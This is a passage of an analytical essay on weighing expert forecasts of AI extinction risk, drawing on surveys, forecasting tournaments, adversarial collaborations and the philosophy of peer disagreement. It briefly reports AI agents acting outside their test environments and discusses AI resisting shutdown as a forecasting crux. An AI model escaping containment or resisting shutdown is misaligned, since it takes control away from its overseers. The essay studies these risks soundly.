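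Field's survey included an experiment that could help separate these explanations. Each respondent rated nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

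This is what one would expect if unfamiliarity weren't the main cause of doubt. But the texts took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text. An experiment that small would miss a moderate effect, and a few pages may not change a view someone has held for years. AI Impacts found that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else, which is further evidence that unfamiliarity doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

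Some of Field's respondents read the arguments and rejected them. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extrapolating from a line on a graph, because if transistors kept shrinking at their historical rate, they would eventually be smaller than physics allows. That is a reasonable objection to a careless forecast of rapid progress, but it doesn't apply to the argument about instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives.

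Sceptics can also reply that knowing a literature is no evidence that the literature is right. Astrologers know far more astrological terms than astronomers do, and are also much more likely to believe in astrology. Goldman accepts that someone who knows all the evidence and opinions in a subject is an expert in a weak sense, even if they are wrong about its main questions. Field's safety researchers are clearly experts in this weak sense, but their knowledge of one another's papers can't settle the dispute over whether they are right about the danger.

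Unfamiliarity can also count against either camp. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. If we discount a sceptic's opinion because he has never read about instrumental convergence, we should also discount a pessimist's somewhat if she has never trained a model, at least where her argument depends on how models behave.

But the sceptics' reply doesn't make an uninformed "no" informative. An expert who has never encountered the argument for instrumental convergence would dismiss the danger whether or not the argument is sound, so his dismissal is almost no evidence against the argument. His answer would be more informative if he could state the argument in terms its supporters accept and then say which step fails.

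## How have confident predictions about AI fared so far?

Nobody can check a forecast about extinction in time to use the result. But experts usually support such forecasts with claims about what AI can do or what engineers can prevent, and readers can already check some of those. The Metafact answers contain several such claims, most of them probably six to eight years old.

### What the panellists got right and wrong

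Matthew O'Brien said that general AI was "not on the horizon", but he gave no date, so the claim is hard to score. If he meant the next few years, he was right by a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). For example, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. These figures imply roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, which is too high to call it "not on the horizon".

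O'Brien's reasons also support uncertainty more than they support his confidence that general AI is "not on the horizon". He told Metafact that researchers don't know how to make a general intelligence and that it's unclear how much more progress they need. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish goals that need only a lot of work from goals that need a new idea. People can often estimate how long the first kind will take. The second kind is harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. If general AI needs an unknown idea, it could be far off or quite close.

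Alan Bundy made a more specific prediction in 2017, and it has held up less well. He expected AI systems to remain useless outside one narrow area for the foreseeable future. A single language model can now write software, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects and forecast political events. Language models are still much better at some tasks than others, which fits Bundy's view that intelligence has many dimensions.

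Scott Fahlman said that recent advances lay in recognising patterns, not in planning or applying general knowledge of the world. This was a fair description of the AI of his day, but it doesn't describe today's. In May 2026 METR, a research organisation, reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Few people could finish a three-hour programming task without planning.

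Forecasting world events is a reasonable test of general knowledge. On ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting skill, several AI systems are now about as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The margins of error overlap, so the systems could be slightly better or worse. In a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters still beat the best bots, according to *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). A bot's rank also depends on which people it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) mentions a bot that ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in a Metaculus cup, but also 33rd against only the 54 people who had answered most of the questions.

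Even if the models only recognise patterns in plans that people have already written, that is enough to produce useful plans, so Fahlman's distinction no longer offers much reassurance. But his main forecast, that AI couldn't take over in the next couple of decades, is still open. Success at software tasks with clear goals and no opponents doesn't show that he was wrong.

Fahlman also warned, in the answer that MacDonald reprints, that low-level programmers "may not be safe for long", and this prediction has been fairly accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies with at most a year's experience fell from 15 percent in 2023 to about 7 percent in late 2025. Some of the institute's forecasters blamed AI for the low junior hiring, while others blamed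 the wider economy.

Yingxu Wang said that machines could not reach or alter the layer of software that constrains them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their test environments. This doesn't strictly refute Wang, because a test environment isn't necessarily the protected layer he had in mind. But he gave that layer as a reason to expect machines to stay within the limits their designers set, and these agents went beyond such limits. O'Brien expected thorough testing and redundant safety checks, which also looks too optimistic, because these failures happened during tests at two leading developers. It is still unclear whether better containment would hold against more capable systems.

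### How forecasters have done since 2022

The panellists' claims are few and vague, but other forecasters have given probabilities for precisely described events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the forecasts on the first 38 questions with known outcomes. Four of those questions concerned AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Both groups gave low probabilities to the results that AI systems later achieved.

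| What AI achieved | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

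On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four outcomes probably happened because language models improved faster than either group expected, so together they provide little more evidence than a single question would, and favour the experts by about 3 to 1. If the questions were independent, the ratios could be multiplied, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

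When the institute scored all the subjects together, the experts lost their advantage and were about as accurate as the superforecasters, partly because the experts had been too hopeful about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. In both AI and green technology, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. The AI experts may have understood their field better, or they may just have been as enthusiastic about their own technology as the green technology experts were about theirs, and their enthusiasm happened to be justified.

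Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

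The superforecasters had given lower estimates of extinction risk than the experts and had underestimated AI by more, but across all participants, accuracy had little or no relation to how worried they were. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their risk estimates for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero.

Forecasting skill may still be relevant to judging the risk. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of anyone's skill, especially when they range from hydrogen prices to mathematics. The groups of participants also differed very little in accuracy, which makes any relationship between accuracy and risk estimates hard to detect. But for now, neither camp can claim to have the better forecasters.

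Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since the tournament. In late 2025 the institute asked a panel how well the best AI would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted a score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The miss looks larger than it was because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and 14 percent would have meant about two. Other models had already solved three of the problems between them, so only two of the five were new for AI.

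In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's measure at the 80 percent success rate, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos.

All these errors are in the same direction, but they don't show that the boldest forecasts are right. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were for far less progress than leaders of AI companies predict when they warn of imminent superintelligence. AI can score far above a forecast of 14 percent on a programming test and still be a long way from superintelligence.

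### Predictions that came too early

People have been making overconfident predictions of rapid progress for much longer. The scientists who proposed the Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field in 1956, thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes this prediction among its five cases. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won a Turing Award and a Nobel prize, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but they still can't.

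In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Almost ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Software has become good at reading some kinds of scan, but replacing a profession also depends on law, cost and the job's other tasks. Armstrong and Sotala mention a similar prediction from 2011, that AI would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade.

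Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions, dating back to the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. About a third of the predictions they attributed to experts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, and those showed much the same pattern. A forecaster who chooses a date that far away can claim to be working on something important with little risk of being proved wrong during their career.

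The best-known conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so some people appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*.

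Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's profession. Researchers working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54 percent of their predictions, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The sparse data suggest that predictions do vary by profession, but they don't show which group was right.

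If people always say that human-level AI is about twenty years away, a listener learns nothing from hearing one more person say it. The same is true if they always say, as Fahlman did, that it *won't* arrive for a couple of decades. Comparing forecasts made at different times can reveal such a habit. If AI researchers always gave the same number of years, their predicted date would get a year later every year. In the AI Impacts surveys, it got earlier. The date by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50 percent chance was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024. The typical answer has therefore changed with events, although it now falls in the same range as many failed predictions.

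Some forecasters of very rapid progress have also revised their predictions in both directions. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that the project's researchers pushed back their expected dates for AGI during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. Revising a forecast isn't a failure, but anyone who heard one of these dates should remember that it changed twice in about a year.

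Predictions of catastrophe are harder to score because many have no date or a distant one. In 2014, the entrepreneur Elon Musk wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was five years away, or ten at most. No AI catastrophe had happened by the end of 2024, but Musk didn't define "seriously dangerous", so his supporters can still dispute that he was wrong. Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction covers three decades. Roman Yampolskiy's "near certain" has no deadline by which it could be proved wrong, so the fact that it hasn't been isn't evidence that he is right.

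Counting failed extinction forecasts would also be an unfair way to judge such warnings, since nobody would be left to record a correct one. Forecasts of smaller disasters are a better test because people can score them whether or not the disaster happens. One example is the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people by 2050.

### How often confident experts are wrong

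The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events for almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). The 284 experts made 82,361 predictions, according to a review of Tetlock's later book, *Superforecasting*. About 15 percent of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 percent of the events they called sure things didn't. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that Tetlock found a "curiously inverse relationship" between how well forecasters thought they were doing and how well they did.

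These figures show roughly how much an expert's "impossible" should have changed the odds. With three possible outcomes, each has on average a one-in-three chance, or odds of 1 to 2. Outcomes that experts called impossible happened 15 percent of the time, or at odds of about 1 to 5.7. Calling an outcome impossible was therefore a reason to divide its odds by about 2.8, rather than reduce them to zero as the word literally implies. Similarly, calling an outcome a sure thing was a reason to multiply its odds by about 5.4.

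If experts on AI risk were as reliable as Tetlock's experts, a listener who thought a catastrophe 50 percent likely would move to 26 percent after hearing that it was practically impossible, and to 84 percent after hearing that it was certain. Both shifts are probably too large for a question about extinction, because most of Tetlock's questions covered five years or less and his experts were less accurate about more distant events.

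*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the short run. Tetlock and his colleagues reject the conclusion, which some readers draw from his work, that experts know nothing about the future. His 2005 book showed that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, but not that they did no better than chance.

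The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the pattern holds for AI, the experts' modest advantage on the 2022 benchmark questions is a reason to give their longer-range forecasts of capabilities somewhat more weight than the superforecasters', but not to accept anyone's certainty.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel offers another way to correct for overconfidence. Karger and colleagues found that about half of the variation in its forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A listener who has heard only one expert's range of likely outcomes should therefore make it about 40 percent wider to reflect the uncertainty of the whole panel. (If the variance doubles, the spread grows by the square root of two.)

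### Does a record on capabilities carry over to danger?

Underestimating AI counts most against experts whose reassurance depended on AI staying weak, as O'Brien's, Bundy's and Fahlman's partly did. But when a reason for reassurance turns out to be wrong, a listener should only undo the effect it had on her estimate. If she lowered her estimate of the chance that AI poses an existential threat from 50 to 38 percent because Fahlman said AI couldn't plan, she should return to about 50 percent now that it can. Learning that machines can plan may be a further reason for concern, but she would have to judge that separately.

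Fahlman's second reason, that machines won't develop a drive to dominate, doesn't depend on how capable they are. A model's score on a mathematics test is no evidence about what it will try to do. An expert could therefore be wrong about every benchmark and still be right about the danger, while a forecaster who predicted them all correctly might know a lot about trends in computing and nothing about whether people can control the resulting systems.

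Capabilities do affect the total risk by making rapid progress more likely. The institute's median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 were 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. If the recent surprises raise a listener's probability of rapid progress from 20 to 50 percent, her estimate of the risk rises from 3.6 to 6 percent. Even if she were certain of rapid progress, her estimate would only reach 10 percent. To go higher, she would need a reason to think rapid progress is more dangerous than the median expert believes.

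Evidence about how AI systems behave is more relevant than benchmark scores, and some of it favours Yampolskiy. He argued that nobody can fully control advanced AI, and the agents that left their test environments are the kind of failure he would expect. However, someone who thinks engineers will learn to control AI by fixing their mistakes would also expect some failures. Suppose such incidents had a 90 percent chance of happening by now if AI is uncontrollable and a 60 percent chance if it is controllable. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a listener who started at 50 percent would raise their probability that AI is uncontrollable to 60 percent. That is far short of "near certain", and the probability that AI will cause extinction is a separate question.

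## Do experts converge when they argue with one another?

Events haven't yet shown which camp is right about the danger, but experts can test each other's reasons by arguing. If two experts disagree because each has seen evidence that the other hasn't, sharing that evidence should lead them to agree. The two inspectors in the factory example would agree as soon as one told the other about the leak. If experts share what they know and still disagree, they must differ in their starting assumptions or in judgements that no evidence has yet corrected.

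*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses Robert Aumann's theorem about people who reason perfectly by Bayes' rule and start from identical priors, meaning the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. If their current probabilities are common knowledge (each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows hers, and so on), those probabilities must be the same. Real people may fail to meet any of these conditions. The paper questions the assumption of identical priors and adds that people may find it hard to make their honest estimates common knowledge. When experts still disagree after a long discussion, it is useful to ask which condition failed.

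### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose short-range questions the institute later scored, also tested whether participants could persuade one another. It ran from June to October with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction so that the two groups would converge on good estimates.

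Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both while working in teams. The institute offered prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because it couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate long-range forecasts, it also had participants predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and paid them more for coming close. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gave everyone a financial reason to understand the other side.

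The table shows median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, which the institute defined to include the population falling below 5,000.

| Extinction from AI by | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only about 8 times for 2100. Opinions varied even more within each group. Most of the AI experts' estimates for 2100 were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. Among superforecasters who didn't answer zero, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Much of that ratio comes from differences between tiny numbers, such as one in a million and one in a trillion, which would rarely affect what anyone does. The spread among the experts matters more because some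 of them think AI is a minor danger and others expect it to kill everyone.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few participants changed their minds during the discussions, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hadn't materially moved either side. Participants also couldn't settle the matter by deferring to the better forecasters, because the Forecasting Research Institute later found that accuracy was unrelated to worry about the risk.

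### Why so few people moved

Karger and colleagues think the result would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. That carries less risk of embarrassment, they argue, when nobody will be able to show them the right answer. In support, they report that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

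The first finding is weak evidence for their explanation, because someone who sincerely believes that the danger will come from machines much more capable than today's would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second finding is stronger evidence, because people who had listened carefully to the other side for months should have known roughly what it thought. Superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have known their colleagues' habits.

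The discussion may also have been too poor to change anyone's mind. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant doubted that comment threads suited such complex subjects and wished for calls to dig into people's assumptions. Another said that feedback usually took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A commenter pointed out that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One superforecaster complained that the organisers spread the arguments over 59 questions instead of concentrating on a few, such as how suddenly AI might pass the human level.

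Different expectations about the pace of AI explain part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI, defined this time as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' estimate therefore fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. The comparison is rough, because the second question asked about extinction from any cause. But if the two groups disagreed only about the pace of AI, they should have given about the same answer once both assumed that AGI would arrive.

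The two groups agreed more about where to direct resources. The institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster who thought extinction from AI was very unlikely could still think AI was the most neglected threat.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller study that avoided most of these problems. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that 11 of the 22 participants were sceptical about the risk and 11 were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation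 that paid for the study, and by people in effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI.

The participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year. This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of existential risk because it excludes a future in which many prosperous people have permanently lost control to machines.

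| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, but argument doesn't explain all of the change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They would have heard that news without taking part in the study.

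Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. The participants may have been unusually hard to persuade, though, since the institute chose them for their strong disagreement. Two experts who start with estimates of 2 and 8 percent might converge more easily.

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't reliably produce agreement either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer, such as that they had learned when each side's theory holds. Some of those scholars had run joint studies that showed where each theory worked, but the participants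 in the AI project had no experiment that could show in eight weeks whether humanity would survive the century.

### The questions that divided them

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Most of these were about what would happen by 2030. One of the best was whether testers would find by then that an AI system could operate autonomously, including by resisting attempts to shut it down outside a controlled environment. The institute calculated that learning the answer would shrink the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

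This seems very little for a question that both sides considered important, but one of the institute's illustrations helps to explain it. A concerned participant puts the risk at 25 percent and finds an event, with a 20 percent chance of happening, that would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent. If it doesn't happen, her estimate will rise to 29.7 percent. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their chances, must equal her current 25 percent, because if she expected to be less worried on average after learning the answer, she should be less worried already. The result that would greatly change her view is therefore unlikely, and the one she expects would move her estimate by less than 5 points.

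A sceptic in the same illustration starts at 1 percent and would move to 3.4 or 0.4 percent. Tripling an estimate is a large change for a forecaster, but it would still leave him far from 25 percent. Most of the disagreement will therefore probably remain, whatever the participants learn by 2030.

The groups' forecasts were much closer when they considered the next thousand years. The sceptics' median forecast was a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity, and the concerned group's was 40 percent. Severe harm included extinction, the population falling by half, and average well-being dropping below 4 on a scale of 10. The institute had changed both the period and the range of outcomes, so these figures don't show how much of the agreement came from the longer period. The sceptics may have thought extinction nearly as unlikely as before and put most of their 30 percent on misery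 or population decline. Still, someone who hears only that the sceptics gave AI a 0.12 percent chance of causing catastrophe this century would badly underestimate the risk they see in AI.

Some sceptics did not find their own low estimates reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the right policy would be the same whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent.

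The institute traced the remaining disagreement about this century to four questions. How long will AI take to far surpass people in every relevant field? How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction? Would killing everyone be difficult even for a very advanced AI? How well will society respond to the danger? Some tournament teams had stressed the third question, pointing out that a catastrophe would have to reach uncontacted tribes and remote islands to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

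The two groups approached these questions with different ideas about what usually happens in the world. The sceptics reasoned that the world tends to change slowly, which makes a rapid extinction improbable. The concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future. Both observations are true, and neither side could settle which is the better comparison for AI by telling the other more facts. This is a difference in priors, and Aumann's theorem assumes that people share the same priors.

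One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Being swayed by this could be reasonable, because peers who change their minds may have learned something important. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this explanation was more likely, but they couldn't rule out that people simply follow their friends. If they do, a camp might hold the same view for years because each member is waiting for the others to change, and its unanimity would be much weaker evidence than its size suggests.

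### What repeated anonymous rounds can do

In open debate, people may defend a position because they have taken it in public. The Delphi method tries to prevent this by keeping experts anonymous and letting them revise their answers privately. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* first rated the risks in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of the group's answers and the reasons others had given anonymously, and could change their own ratings. Anonymity also keeps a famous professor's answer from carrying extra weight. The repeated rounds let experts correct answers that differed only because they had misread a definition.

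Experts rated the severity of each risk by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert could put most of her points on moderate harm and still leave 10 for catastrophe, which a single verdict wouldn't show. But the main text gives no figures for how much these answers narrowed between rounds, so readers can't tell from it how far the exchange of reasons moved the experts. About a fifth of them dropped out before the third round. The survey also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

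Experts still disagreed widely at the end, however much their views had narrowed. Their typical estimates of the expected harm were similar, but they differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing goals of their own, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime. The comments they read between rounds about AI systems' goals resembled the dispute between Scott Fahlman and his critics, and included the view that systems capable of deception already exist and the view that AI has no real goals and only reflects human values.

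Averages can hide how much experts disagree. On average, the panel gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, by the study's broad definition, within five years. The 95 percent interval, from 16.9 to 26.4 percent, shows how precisely the study measured that average, not the range that contains nearly all the experts' answers.

The researchers concluded that the method had exposed these disagreements without resolving them and suggested that adversarial collaboration might do better. The 2023 project gives little reason to expect that, at least for extinction, though it did identify what the two sides disagreed about in much more detail than averages can.

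### Should an expert give way to an equal?

These studies show that experts seldom change their minds, but they don't show whether experts should. Philosophers have studied that question through disagreements between peers, people who are equally well informed about a subject and equally good at judging it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagined two friends, equally reliable in the past, who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen argued that each should become much less confident and consider the two answers about equally likely to be right.

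Adam Elga defended a general version of this, known as the equal-weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). If one of the friends thinks, before they do the sum, that they would be equally likely to be right if they disagreed, she should still think so once they do disagree, however obvious her own result seems. Elga pointed out that if she favoured herself every time, she would conclude after many disagreements that she was the better judge, without ever having checked an answer.

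Thomas Kelly objected in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that splitting the difference ignores how well each person reasoned. If one friend adds up a bill correctly, the figures support her answer even after the other friend makes a mistake. Kelly accepted that the disagreement is evidence too, but he thought it should be added to the original evidence instead of replacing it. Otherwise two people who had both badly misread their evidence could become reasonable just by splitting the difference.

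The more extreme an expert's estimate of the risk from AI is, the more completely she has to dismiss the experts who disagree in order to keep it. Suppose she puts the risk at 0.1 percent and knows that Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10 to 20 percent. If she considers him a peer, the equal-weight view requires her to revise her estimate. Even if she thinks there is only one chance in ten that his judgement is better than hers, her estimate rises to about 1.6 percent, sixteen times the original (a tenth of 15 percent, the midpoint of his range, plus nine tenths of 0.1 percent). Similarly, if an expert who is 99 percent sure of catastrophe gives one chance in ten to Yann LeCun's view that the risk is effectively zero, her estimate falls to 89 percent, and her probability that humanity avoids catastrophe rises from 1 percent to 11 percent.

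She may have good grounds to dismiss some of them. In Christensen's example, if a friend announced that each person owed $450, more than the whole bill, the others would know it was a mistake without redoing the sum. The tournament had similar cases. One forecaster gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, since anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. An expert can ignore that answer whatever she thinks about AI. Hinton's and LeCun's estimates contain no such error. If her only reason to discount one of them is that he is wrong about the risk, her reasoning is circular.

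Elga allowed that opponents in a dispute such as the one over abortion often disagree about so many related questions that neither must regard the other as a peer. Experts on AI risk may be in that position, given how differently the two groups in the collaboration viewed theoretical arguments and the pace of change. A sceptic could say that Hinton relies on a kind of reasoning that usually fails, and Hinton could say the same of a sceptic who assumes that the future will resemble the past, but neither has a record on comparable questions to prove it. Such broad disagreement gives an expert a reason not to move all the way to the midpoint, but it doesn't justify her staying certain.

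Kelly's view is more favorable to an expert who has reasoned better, because she is entitled to keep more of her confidence than her opponent is. But an expert who has reasoned badly will usually believe she has reasoned well, so no expert can tell from her own conviction whether she has reasoned well. A listener is even less able to tell, unless the expert has published her argument and the listener can follow it.

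### When certainty survives an argument

An expert who remains certain after facing capable opponents may have better reasons than they do, but how strongly her certainty suggests this depends on how many experts with poor reasons would also have remained certain. Suppose every expert with good reasons would, and 40 percent of those with poor reasons would. Her certainty would then be 2.5 times as likely if her reasons were good as if they were poor. If 95 percent of those with poor reasons would remain certain, the ratio falls to about 1.05, and her certainty is almost no evidence that her reasons are good. The institute's two studies suggest that the second case is closer to the truth. Neither group in the collaboration moved much, and they ended at 0.12 and 20 percent, so at least one of them was probably far from a sensible estimate.

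An expert on a public panel may not have faced any opponents. Metafact published its panellists' answers side by side, but none of those answers records an argument between them. Fahlman noted a few dissenters among the experts he knew but didn't explain where they had gone wrong. His answer reads roughly as if he had noticed the disagreement without letting it affect his view. He may have had a good reply to the dissenters, but readers can't give him credit for it.

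An expert's certainty is more informative if she can explain where her opponents went wrong without assuming from the start that they did. For instance, she may have data they haven't seen, or have found a faulty step in their argument that other people can check. It also helps if she has said in advance what observation would change her estimate, and by how much, as the participants in the collaboration did. An expert who can't think of any such observation would probably have been certain whatever the evidence was. A proof that people can control a superintelligent system would be an obvious reason for Roman Yampolskiy to change his estimate. But few technologies come with such a proof, so he could remain certain even if AI were quite safe.

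Few experts change their minds, so those who do deserve particular attention. If a sceptic raises her estimate after weeks of argument with the other side, which most sceptics in these studies did not do, the listener should ask which argument or fact persuaded her. If she raised her estimate only because her colleagues had raised theirs, the listener should ask them what persuaded them instead.

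## What do an expert's interests do to the weight of the testimony?

An expert may also stay certain because it is profitable. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0 percent and suggested that people who warn of one have hidden motives. Huang himself has an obvious commercial reason to reassure people.

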